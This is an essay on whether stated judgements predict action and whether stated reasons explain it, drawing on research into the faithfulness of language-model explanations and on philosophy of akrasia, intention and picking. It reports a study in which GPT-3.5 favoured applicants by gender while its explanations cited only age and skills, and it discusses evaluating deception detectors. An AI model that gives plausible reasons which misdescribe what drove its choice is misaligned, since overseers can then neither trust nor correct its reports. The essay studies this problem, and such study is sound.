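# Whether stated judgements predict action and stated reasons explain it, in people and language-model agents

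## What is being asked when we compare words, actions and reasons?

People say what they think is best, what they are going to do and why. Other people plan around these statements, which are often the only evidence about a decision until it has had effects. Philosophers have asked how a practical judgement, a conclusion about which available action is best all things considered, leads to action. Psychologists have measured how often people do what they said they would. Researchers now ask similar questions about language-model agents, which combine a text-generating model with the means to place an order, edit a file or make a move in a game. These agents usually produce a lot of text about what they are doing.

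Two questions about such statements are easily confused. The predictive question is whether the statement predicts the action, for example whether a person or model that says "B is best" or "I will do B" then does B. The explanatory question is whether the stated reason produced the choice, for example whether one that says "because B is cheaper" did choose B because of its price.

Suppose a firm has an agent, which might be a clerk or a program, buy its cardboard boxes. Supplier A delivers faster and supplier B charges less. The agent writes that B is best because B is cheaper, and that it will order from B.

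The agent ordered from B, so the forecast was right. But this agent always picks the first supplier on the list, which was B. It would still have ordered from B if the prices had been equal, and it would have ordered from A if A had been listed first, whatever the prices, so price did not affect its choice. A manager who believed the stated reason would wrongly expect A to win the next order by cutting its price.

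Now suppose the same words come from an agent whose judgement did depend on price. If the prices had been equal, it would have written that A was best. It still places the order with A, perhaps because last month's order form was still open with A's name on it. This agent correctly named price as the reason for its judgement, but its forecast of the order was wrong. Price explains the judgement and the old form explains the order, so we can't answer "was that the real reason?" until we know whether the question is about the judgement or the order.

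### Testing a forecast and testing a reason

To test whether statements predict actions, an observer records each statement, waits for the action and counts how often the two match. That count must be compared with a baseline. If the agent orders from B in 90 cases out of 100, someone who always guesses "B" is right 90 times without reading the statements, so statements that come true 91 times add almost nothing to the prediction. When statements come in degrees, such as a rating from 0 to 10 of how likely an order is, researchers often report a correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one falls in exact step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (both rise in exact step). A correlation does not show that either quantity causes the other.

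The explanatory question is harder, because a false reason can read exactly like a true one. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separated an explanation's plausibility, how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. A stated reason is faithful if it names factors that influenced the output in the way stated. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to describe how the program reached it. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the process may be the worst case. "Because B is cheaper" is plausible in both versions of the supplier story, so a closer reading of it can't show whether it is faithful.

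We can test whether a factor influenced a choice by changing it and seeing whether the choice changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to compare two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, the model still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

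Their general procedure starts from a list of the factors in a question. For each factor they rewrite the question so that only this factor takes a new value, and they sample many answers to both versions. The causal effect of the factor is the distance between the two sets of answers, averaged over the *n* alternative values the factor could take:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{KL}\big(P(\text{answer}\mid c')\,\|\,P(\text{answer}\mid c)\big)$$

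Here *c* is the original value, *c′* an alternative, and *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. In an invented example, the supplier agent orders from B in 80 runs out of 100. With equal prices it does so in 78, a drop that chance alone would often produce, and the divergence is about 0.001. With the list reversed it does so in 30, and the divergence is about 0.58. If the agent's explanations cite price nearly every time and never cite list position, they credit the factor that had little effect and omit the one that had a large effect. Matton and colleagues score faithfulness as the correlation, across all the factors in a question, between the size of each factor's effect and how often the explanations treat that factor as influential. Because a correlation ignores overall levels, this score shows whether the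 explanations stress the right factors, but not whether they mention all of them too often.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, remove an attribute from a comparison in two ways. They "equalise" it by giving both options the same middling level, or "drop" it from the description. For the suppliers, this would mean quoting the same price for both or quoting no prices. The two methods can give different results, because an agent that sees no prices may guess them.

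The one-factor test can also miss real causes. Suppose B is both cheaper and faster, and either advantage alone would have won it the order. With equal prices B still wins on speed, and with equal delivery times it still wins on price, so neither factor seems to matter when tested alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a man who was both stabbed and poisoned, and would have died from either alone. The paper pairs this with preemption, in which one cause stops another from operating, as when a lender rejects a woman because of her sex and so never reaches the bad credit record that would have led to rejection anyway. Changing factors in combination while holding others fixed can reveal these causes, for instance by giving both suppliers the same delivery time and then varying only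 the price. If B still wins the order without its price advantage, that is therefore good evidence against "because B is cheaper", but it is conclusive only once someone has checked what else could have won B the order.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, similarly object that a test that varies one concept at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how factors interact. They start from the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. If a model gives different verdicts on heart disease for two patients who differ only in age, then age mattered, and a faithful explanation of one verdict should help a reader predict the other. The predictive and explanatory questions are closest here, but they are still distinct. The observer is predicting the model's answer in a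 similar case, which is different from checking whether the model does what it said it would do. An explanation can also be useful for prediction without identifying the cause. If B is listed first whenever it is cheaper, "because B is cheaper" will predict the orders very well even when list position alone determines the choice.

Asking for a reason may also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this concern about language models, whose accuracy can shift when a prompt asks for an explanation. Mayne and colleagues randomised whether the answer or the explanation came first, which keeps one order from affecting all the results but does not show what the model would have chosen if it had not been asked to explain. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every such test is a proxy that relies on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models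 with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary typically has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that everything earlier in the sequence influences what comes next, including what the model itself has produced. This matters when we ask whether stated judgements predict action. When an agent writes "I will order from B" and then generates the order, the announcement is part of the input to the order, so it may come true partly because the agent wrote it. An answer that the same model gave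 in a separate conversation has no such influence.

Picking the token usually involves chance. The model gives each token *v* a score *z*, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard rule for turning scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The number τ is the temperature. If the token "B" scores one point above "A" and no other token is in the running, B comes out 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 100%. At ordinary settings, the same prompt can lead to different orders on different runs, so a single mismatch between announcement and order may be due to chance, and experimenters have to repeat their trials.

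The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, using either human preferences or results that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. For models trained to reason, Barolo describes a reward for correct answers combined with measures to keep the language consistent and readable. On that description, the training does not reward the model for giving a true account of how it reached its answer.

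The chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer or action, can help the model work out what to answer or do. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a problem that needs more computation than one pass allows can be spread over many. Yet *State over Tokens* (2025) cautions that the text can be a valid proof without describing the computation the model performed.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes its input. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one piece of information from them, such as whether a statement is honest. A probe might in principle detect which supplier an agent is going to choose before any text names one. This would provide evidence beyond the agent's words and actions, but training the probe requires examples with trustworthy labels.

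A model on its own only produces text. Barolo gives the example of a question about today's weather in Vienna, which a model cannot answer from its training data, however much it has. Developers therefore give models tools. To use one, the model generates a short structured text with the name of a function and its settings. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. An agent repeats this cycle, often many times, until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term scaffolding for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. The purchasing agent would place its order by generating a line that names an ordering function and gives B as the supplier.

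### Speech and action in one stream of text

People sometimes act by speaking, as when a clerk phones in an order, but a language model can act only this way. OpenAI's guide to its harmony format, the message layout for its gpt-oss models, contains an example in which a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model first notes that it needs the weather tool, then writes a message addressed to the tool that contains the city's name. Software turns both messages into tokens in a single sequence. The format also provides for a "preamble" that tells the user which tools the model is about to call. A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, reproduces a passage of the guide that assigns the preamble to a channel named "commentary". OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* assigns function calls to the same channel. An announcement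 and the action it describes can therefore appear in one channel, and the main difference between them is whether they are addressed to the user or the tool.

In reinforcement learning notation, every token is an "action", so the word "cheaper" in an explanation is as much an action as the order it explains. Comparing words with deeds requires a narrower definition, in which an action is an output that something outside the model carries out or counts as a move, such as a tool call that software executes. Many experiments are borderline cases. Freedman and Toni had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and reply with a line such as "A. Safety.", which gives the option and the attribute that mattered most. The choice and the reason are both text in the same short reply, and no patient receives the chosen drug. Experiments need to test how far such results apply to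 agents with real tools.

It is hard to say what a model believes or intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. Given any two of belief, desire and action, we can often guess the third. For example, we know that a dog wants food, so we can tell what it believes about an unattended plate from how it behaves around it. With a language model, nobody is sure which desires to attribute to it, if any, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt. It also takes up roles readily, and a description of a situation can work as an instruction to play a part in it.

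Conduct that contradicts someone's word is the most convincing evidence against it. But as Smith and colleagues point out, if a model only converses, we can only compare its statements with each other, and it is not obvious which should count as its belief. They think agents with tools may be better subjects, since a coding agent has real chances to act against what it has written. They add that behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations.

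Others doubt whether this vocabulary fits language models at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a dispute over whether these models intend to communicate. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 does not, because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in jointly purposeful interaction, while Attah has argued for communicative intentions in a weak sense. Researchers can still run both tests described above, counting how often "I will order from B" precedes an order from B and equalising the prices, without deciding whether the agent intended anything.

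The results still bear on the dispute. If believing something means behaving in predictable ways, we have reason to doubt that an agent that keeps writing "B is best" but keeps ordering from A ever judged B best. Some philosophers hold instead that a belief requires an internal structure that represents its content. They can say that the agent did judge B best but that this judgement didn't determine what it ordered, and they would look for the judgement in the model's activations.

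## How does a judgement lead to action, and how can it fail to?

Deciding that an option is best is different from deciding to take it. Holton's *The Act of Choice* places both in a sequence of four steps. The agent first deliberates, considering the options, their likely consequences and how they fit her desires and existing plans. She then decides that one action is best, forming a belief that is her practical judgement. Next she decides to do that action, forming an intention. Finally she acts, and arranges her other plans around what she is doing.

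Henden's *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will* (2004) gives an example of a judgement failing to lead to action. It is late at a party, and a guest has an important day at work tomorrow. When a friend offers him another drink, he goes through his reasons again and judges that, all things considered, he should go home. Without changing his mind, he takes the drink and stays another hour. Most of us have done something like this, or think we have, but philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether it can happen as described. Their answers lead to very different expectations about how well a sincere judgement predicts action.

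### From weighing reasons to acting

Aristotle described deliberation as working backwards from an end, through the means to it, until the agent reaches something she can do at once. He thought this process produces *prohairesis*, usually translated as "deliberate choice", which is a desire for something in the agent's own power. Radoilska's *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2012) interprets this to mean that someone who makes such a choice has specified and endorsed both a goal and a way of reaching it, so her choice is closer to a plan than to a wish.

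The reasoning can also take the form of a practical syllogism, which combines a general premise about what one should do with a particular premise about the situation. In one of Aristotle's examples, the premises are that one should taste everything sweet and that this thing is sweet. A person who puts the two together tastes it, if she is able to and nothing stops her. In *On the Movement of Animals*, he says that the conclusion is the action itself. Taken literally, this means that no one can reach the conclusion and fail to act on it.

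If the conclusion is a judgement, a person can reach it and still not act on it. Tappolet, in *Weakness of Will*, reports Amelie Rorty's survey of where such reasoning can break down. The guest may accept a general premise that conflicts with his own ends, perhaps that one should never refuse a friend. He may misread the situation and tell himself that a small glass doesn't count. He may have both premises right and not draw the conclusion. Or he may conclude that he should go home, but stay anyway. He acts against his practical judgement only in the last case. In the others he never makes that judgement, so he can't sincerely state it, and his drinking doesn't conflict with anything he sincerely said.

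Michael Bratman's planning theory (*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, 1987) explains what an intention adds to a judgement or a desire. The guest can want both to stay and to sleep, and can compare the two all evening. Once he intends to catch the 11.40 bus, he has settled the question and starts working out how to leave, which means finding his coat and saying goodbye by half past eleven. He turns down a card game that would run past midnight, and his flatmate can count on him to lock up. The plan may be sketchy, and he can reconsider it if something important happens, but he doesn't do so every time someone offers him a drink.

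Unlike desires, intentions must also fit together. Henden gives Bratman's constraint that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should be possible and rational to intend both. The guest can want to be at home and at the card table at midnight, but he can't rationally intend both. All this makes an intention a better guide to action than a judgement. A person can say "it would be best to leave" without having decided anything, but someone who intends to leave has begun to organise the evening around it.

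Holton argues that we need a separate act of choice because we often have to act without having judged which option is best. Ranking options takes time and knowledge, and we frequently have several that look good and no way to order them before we must act. This is his answer to a dilemma. Either deciding to do something is just deciding that it is best, and there is no separate act of choice, or the two are distinct, and choice seems only to add a point at which we can go wrong. Holton thinks that once the question of what to do has come up, choice is typically both necessary for action and enough to produce it, although we can act from habit or instinct without choosing.

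Choosing in this way is different from picking, in which no reason or preference favours the option taken. Holton mentions nurses in neonatal units, who learn to make good choices without knowing how they do it. A nurse may call a doctor because she has registered a pattern in a baby's skin colour, without first believing that calling was her best option. She may then infer from her choice that calling must be best. If she says so while reaching for the phone, her statement matches what she does next. But the judgement came after the choice and can't have produced it, so an honest statement can predict an action without explaining it.

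### What "I will" expresses, and what rationality requires

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The first is normally a forecast, which the speaker can support with evidence such as how her stomach feels. If we ask "why?" about the second, we expect a reason for walking rather than evidence that a walk is likely.

She illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine although butter is on his list. His mistake is in what he did, and he wouldn't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the notes, and changing the word does correct it.

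"I will go home" works like the shopping list. If the guest says it and stays, the sentence turns out false and misleads anyone who relied on it, but he didn't misread any evidence about himself. If he never changed his mind, his mistake was to stay. Someone who only wants to predict what the guest will do can count the mismatch as an error, but it doesn't show that he didn't mean what he said.

The guest could also predict his own behaviour from evidence, as the detective would, by saying "I always say I'm leaving, and I'm always here at one." This forecast may well be more accurate than his announcement. So a person asked what he will do can honestly answer either by stating his intention or by estimating whether he will keep to it.

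John Broome thinks it is a failure of rationality to judge that you ought to do something and not intend to do it. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), he defends what he calls the enkratic requirement which, put briefly, is that rationality requires you to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. "Enkratic" comes from the Greek word for self-control, the opposite of akrasia. The full version applies only when you believe that your intention would bring the thing about and that it would not happen otherwise. This excludes cases in which intending would be pointless, such as things you think are outside your control or will happen anyway.

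Broome's requirement applies to the combination of belief and intention. The guest breaks it if he believes that he ought to leave but doesn't intend to. He can comply either by forming the intention or by no longer believing that he ought to leave. His belief alone doesn't require him to intend to leave, which is a sensible result because people are sometimes mistaken about what they ought to do. The requirement is a standard, so it helps us predict what people will do only to the extent that they meet it. It also covers only the move from judgement to intention. Hinchman, in *Receptivity and the Will* (2009), calls a failure at this step the first akratic break. A person can form the intention and still not carry it out.

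### The case for saying that it can't happen

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows or believes he could take a better course will continue on his present one. He explains apparent exceptions as errors of measurement, in which people overestimate a pleasure close at hand because it looks larger than it is, as a nearby object does. If Socrates is right, the guest did not act against his judgement, because when he took the glass he thought that staying was better.

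Aristotle objected that this conflicts with what we plainly observe, but he conceded that the akratic person knows what he should do only in a way. Radoilska cites two of Aristotle's comparisons for this kind of knowledge, to what we know while asleep and to what beginners know when they have learned the right conclusions but not the argument for them. Some akratic people act on impulse before they have assessed the situation, while others deliberate, reach the right answer and fail to act on it. Both act voluntarily but not from deliberate choice. Aristotle adds that we should treat what such people say like the words of actors on a stage. On his account, a guest who says "I really should go" may be honest and still lack the kind of knowledge that leads to action.

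R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, defended Socrates' denial in a new way, by appealing to the meaning of evaluative words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Hare's argument. A judgement such as "I ought to go home" is meant to guide conduct, and it can do so only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?" That answer must be a command to oneself, such as "Let me go home", rather than a description of the facts. Sincerely assenting to such a command means carrying it out, if the occasion has come and one is able to. On this view, if the guest could have left and did not, he did not really judge that he ought to.

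Hare had two explanations for apparent counterexamples. Some people are psychologically unable to do what they think they ought, like Medea when she is overcome by her passions. Others use "ought" as if in inverted commas, and mean only that most people would say they ought to. Both happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin wrote that people often succumb to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". In his example, he takes two segments of an ice-cream bombe at High Table when there is only one for each diner, and he does it without snatching them or wolfing them down.

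On Hare's view, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they are able to. But an observer can't use this to predict whether the guest will leave, because Hare's test of whether the guest's judgement is sincere is whether he leaves.

Hare thought that the only alternative was to treat "best" like any other description. Thinking an action best and not doing it would then be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another. Bratman calls this position extreme externalism, and thinks we should not accept it, because reasoning about what would be best would have no closer tie to action than reasoning about what would be chic, and would matter only to people who happened to care about it. A judgement about what is best would then predict action only in those people.

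### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) looks for a position between these two. He held that judgement is tied to motivation and that akrasia nevertheless occurs. In slightly shortened form, he accepted three principles:

1. Someone who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and thinks he is free to do either, will do *a* if he intentionally does one of them.
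2. Someone who judges that *a* would be better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.
3. There are akratic actions.

Let *a* be going home and *b* staying for the drink. The guest judges that going home would be better. By the second principle, he wants to go home more than he wants to stay. By the first, if he intentionally does either, he goes home. But he intentionally stays, as the third principle allows. It seems that one of the three principles must be rejected.

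Davidson kept them all by looking harder at the judgement. Practical reasoning begins with judgements that one option is better in some respect, or in the light of some consideration. The guest's reasoning might contain these:

- In the light of tomorrow's work, going home is better than staying.
- In the light of how much fun the party is, staying is better than going home.
- In the light of everything relevant, going home is better than staying.
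- Staying is better than going home.

The first two don't contradict each other, because each is relative to a different consideration. The third takes in every consideration the guest thinks relevant, but it is still relative to them. Davidson calls such relative judgements conditional. The last is unconditional, or "all-out", because it ranks the options without reference to any reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who may think that the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

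Davidson defined akrasia as intentionally doing one thing while judging that, all things considered, another available action would be better. That judgement, the third in the list, is conditional. His first two principles concern unconditional judgements, such as the fourth. The guest judges conditionally that going home is better, but he judges unconditionally that staying is better and acts on that judgement. He does not contradict himself, and all three principles are true.

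The guest is still irrational, because he breaks Davidson's "principle of continence", which directs us to perform the action we judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available. He has a reason for drinking, since he is enjoying himself, but by his own weighing of the reasons he has none for drinking rather than going home. So he can't make full sense of his own action. If we ask why he stayed, "because it was fun" is a true and faithful answer, but it doesn't explain why he acted on that reason instead of the ones he judged stronger.

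On Davidson's account, an unconditional judgement always predicts which of two options a person will intentionally take, provided he thinks himself free to take either. A conditional judgement predicts this only as reliably as he follows the principle of continence. Observers have trouble telling the two apart because people don't say which kind they are expressing. "It would be best to go home" might express either, and even the speaker may not be able to tell us which.

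Critics have doubted Davidson's view that intending an action involves judging unconditionally that it is better. Henden describes a tram driver who can steer but not stop. Men are working on one of two lines ahead, and he doesn't know which. They are slightly more likely to be on the left-hand line, so he goes right. He intends to go right, but he is too unsure of the facts to judge unconditionally that going right is better. Options that seem equally good raise a similar difficulty, because a person can intend to take one without thinking it better than the other.

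Another objection is that the guest would have to be too irrational. We would call it lunacy if someone believed that, on all the evidence, smoking probably causes cancer, and concluded from this that it probably doesn't. Ordinary weakness of will doesn't seem so extreme. The guest seems to reason well enough but fail to act accordingly. Henden's own suggestion is that practical reasoning can end in a judgement that an action is "action-worthy", meaning good enough to go ahead with. Such a judgement doesn't have to involve a comparison, so the guest can think the drink worth having without thinking it better than leaving.

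### Clear-eyed akrasia

In Bratman's counterexample to Davidson, a man called Sam is well into a bottle of wine although he must be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. He seems to have finished deliberating and reached an unconditional judgement against drinking, yet he drinks, which Davidson's principles rule out. As Tenenbaum notes in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, David Pears also held that people can act against an all-out judgement. Pears called this last-ditch akrasia, because it survives to the end of the agent's reasoning.

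Alfred Mele defines "strict akratic action" as free, intentional action that conflicts with a judgement the agent holds at the time. He explains it by distinguishing how strongly a want moves us from how highly we value its object. The two usually go together, but a reward that seems close can attract us much more than we value it on reflection. Michael Stocker similarly points to mood, energy and interest, which affect what we do without changing what we think best. On this kind of view, a sincere judgement is one influence among several, and it should predict action well when the alternatives are dull or distant and poorly when a tempting one is immediately available.

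If Sam's craving overpowers his judgement, his case starts to look like Medea's, and it is hard to explain why he acts freely. Gary Watson accepts this result. He considers why a weak-willed person didn't resist. If the person chose not to, or thought resistance not worth the effort, he changed his mind about what was best. If he underestimated the effort required, he made a mistake that is different from weakness of will. Watson concludes that the person was unable to resist. In Watson's view, he differs from a compulsive person because normal self-control would have been enough, and he is to blame for not having developed it.

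A sceptic can also say that Sam's judgement changed and then changed back. Tenenbaum discusses this possibility in connection with the psychologist George Ainslie, who argues that we discount future rewards steeply when the delay is short and more gently when it is long. A common formula for such hyperbolic discounting is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *A* is the size of a reward, *D* the delay before it, *k* a measure of impatience and *V* its value now. In an invented case, a drink on Sunday is worth 5, a clear head on Monday is worth 10, and *k* is 2 per day. On the previous Tuesday, five days before the drink, the drink has a value of about 0.45 and the clear head about 0.77, so the drinker prefers to abstain. When the drink is in front of him, its value is 5 and that of the clear head about 3.3. The preference switches half a day beforehand. If he discounted by a constant percentage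 a day, both values would rise in step and it would never switch.

If his judgement changes with his preference, he always does what he thinks best at the time. His statement on Tuesday fails to predict what he does on Sunday only because his judgement has changed since then. If someone asked him at the bar, he would say that having the drink was best, and his answer would correctly predict what he did next.

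Tenenbaum thinks this can't explain every case. He imagines a divorce lawyer who knows salacious stories about a famous client. The lawyer knows that repeating them would be wrong and could end her career, and she has often resisted the temptation. At a party she tells one, and regrets it immediately. To deny that this was akrasia, we would have to suppose that she dropped a well-founded, long-held judgement for reasons she could see were bad, then took it up again seconds later with no new evidence. That explanation is more complicated than akrasia, and the behaviour it describes is no less irrational.

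The argument works because the lawyer's judgement was stable and well grounded. When someone has only just formed a judgement, or holds it for poor reasons, a change of mind is a natural explanation for why her action doesn't match it. A single statement and a single action can't show whether she changed her mind or acted against her judgement, so an observer also needs to know the judgement's history.

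### Weakness of will as giving up a resolution

Holton thinks the debate has applied the term "weakness of will" to the wrong thing. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a man who is convinced by all the arguments that he should give up meat but keeps eating it. This man is akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in whenever there is steak, we would call him weak-willed. But if he cheerfully admits the inconsistency and says he has never intended to stop, we would not normally call his conduct weak, though it is odd and perhaps blameworthy.

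Holton calls an intention a resolution when we form it partly to defeat inclinations that we expect to feel later. On his account, weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution in response to those inclinations. Some revisions are reasonable. If someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, but drinks after one because the thirst is far worse than he imagined, he is not weak-willed, and it would have been stubborn to hold out.

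A resolution can rule out a particular act that a standing preference leaves open. A smoker may want to give up soon and also want, whenever someone offers her a cigarette, to smoke that one. No single cigarette prevents her from giving up soon, so if she acts on her strongest desire each time, she may never stop, although she has sincerely preferred to stop all along. If she resolves to stop on Monday, smoking even one cigarette that day breaks the resolution. Holton argues that keeping such a resolution depends on a distinct capacity, willpower, and not just on one desire outweighing another. Keeping one normally takes effort, and he points out that people who act against their inclinations show raised blood pressure and pulse.

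On Holton's account, the way to predict a person's actions is to ask what he has resolved to do and how good he is at keeping to it. The cheerful meat-eater's sincere judgement that he should give up meat is a very poor predictor of what he will eat for dinner, while his equally sincere statement that he isn't going to give it up is a very good one.

Tenenbaum defends the traditional view. In his example, a man with anorexic tendencies resolves never to eat dessert. One evening he reconsiders, decides that he should enjoy himself more, and eats one. He has abandoned the sort of intention Holton describes because of the inclination it was meant to defeat, yet he isn't irrational. Holton could reply that this revision was reasonable. Where giving in is irrational, Tenenbaum thinks a judgement explains why. A problem drinker who has concluded that he should never drink, but has a beer "just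 this once", is equally irrational whether or not he also resolved not to drink. Even someone who decides at a party that one beer would be fine may be acting against his judgement that he shouldn't trust decisions he makes at parties.

Radoilska replies, following Aristotle, that we make resolutions against temptation because we already suffer from akrasia, a conflict between something immediately pleasant and a more demanding good that we recognise but do not fully appreciate. Weakness of will in Holton's sense is then a failed attempt to cope with akrasia, so it can't be the more basic failure. She also thinks that the value of what the person gives up matters. In Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, Neoptolemus agrees to a dishonest plan and then can't bring himself to go through with it. Aristotle did not count this as akrasia, because Neoptolemus abandoned a bad resolution, whereas an akratic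 person acts against a correct assessment.

These replies don't refute Holton's distinction, whichever failure is more basic. Akrasia is acting against what one judges best now, while weakness of will in his sense is failing to keep an earlier resolution, and either can occur without the other. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, explores the further possibility that someone may be strong-willed in acting against her own best judgement. An example might be a hunger striker who has come to think the strike is a mistake but forces herself to continue.

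Alison McIntyre distinguishes people who keep their judgement when they break a resolution from people who revise it. For example, one dieter eats the cake while admitting that she shouldn't, and another eats it after persuading herself that today doesn't count. If acting against one's judgement is what makes a person irrational, the second dieter avoids being irrational by rationalising. McIntyre thinks the first is usually in the better position, because she has at least stayed clear about her reasons. But a test of whether people's latest judgements match their actions would count the second dieter as fully consistent.

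### When acting against one's judgement makes sense

Nomy Arpaly argues that akratic action can be rational, whereas Davidson thought it was always irrational. She describes Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry but is increasingly restless, sad and unmotivated. Whenever Emily considers whether to carry on, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should. In fact her talents don't suit chemistry, and the students who do well on the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgement. Arpaly thinks this is the rational thing to do, because Emily's judgement about what is best is "just another belief", and quitting fits far more of her beliefs and desires than staying does.

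Robert Audi and McIntyre similarly argue that a person can be sensitive to reasons that she doesn't recognise as reasons when she deliberates. McIntyre's example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim but can't do it. Huck's judgement rests mostly on Miss Watson's supposed property rights and leaves out his friendship with Jim, so his action reflects more of what matters than his judgement does. Tenenbaum wonders whether Huck ever made that judgement. Huck acts well and for good reasons, and it isn't obvious why his musings should be better evidence of what he thought best than his conduct. Mark Twain could stipulate that Huck made the judgement, but that wouldn't settle the question if the stipulation didn't make sense.

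Traditionalists can accept that Emily does what she has most reason to do. They say that her thinking is still defective, because she acted against her own conclusion about what that was. Arpaly is asking whether the action fits all of Emily's reasons, and the traditionalists are asking whether she followed a sound procedure in reaching it, so to some extent they are addressing different questions. But the traditionalists also think that a person's judgement about her reasons has special authority over what she does, and Arpaly denies this.

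If Arpaly is right, how well a stated judgement predicts action should be limited by how well it fits the rest of the person's mind. A friend who had watched Emily drag herself to the laboratory for two years might have predicted her departure more accurately than Emily's own report of what she thought best. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the mismatch between her judgement and her action that the action was at fault. Broome's requirement is compatible with this last point, since Emily could satisfy it by changing her mind about the doctorate instead of going back to finish it.

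## What settles a choice when the options are equally good?

People often have to choose between two options that look equally good, so unlike the guest who stays at the party, they have no judgement to act against. The standard example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands midway between two identical bales of hay, has no reason to prefer either and starves. The donkey is named after the medieval philosopher John Buridan, but Champagne (2015) notes in *Don't Be an Ass* that al-Ghazali had already described a man stuck between two equally mouth-watering dates.

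*Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (Ulatowski, 2021) states the problem as three conditions. The agent can have only one of *x* and *y*, prefers neither to the other, and prefers having one of them to having none. The third condition makes starving absurd, because Buridan's donkey has an excellent reason to eat even though it has no reason to eat from the left rather than the right.

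In *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, Weintraub (2012) asks whether a donkey faced with two equally good bales of hay can take one when nothing seems to incline it either way. She separately asks whether it can do so rationally, without a sufficient reason to take that particular bale. She answers yes to both.

Leibniz would have rejected the first answer. As Champagne explains, he thought that a choice without a preference would violate the principle that everything has a sufficient reason, and he supposed that perceptions too faint to notice always decide the choice. Perhaps they do. A shopper may take one of two identical soup cans because it caught the light. But that doesn't mean she preferred it, since she would have been just as content with the other if someone had swapped them while she wasn't looking. Something can cause her to take one can even though her reasons favour neither.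 Taking it is also sensible, because she wants soup, has nothing against this can, and would only delay her meal by waiting for a better reason.

### Picking, choosing and drawing lots

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called selecting between equally good options "picking". By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of someone who offers you a bowl of identical-looking sweets and lets you take only one.

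Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as relying on a causal process unrelated to reasons. Champagne resists such causal explanations. Jon Elster had suggested that someone might pick an option because it caught their eye, and Champagne replies that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing. He would rather accept a separate power of selection. Stone's account seems better, because lighting might lead a shopper to take the best-lit can even though the shopper does not value good lighting.

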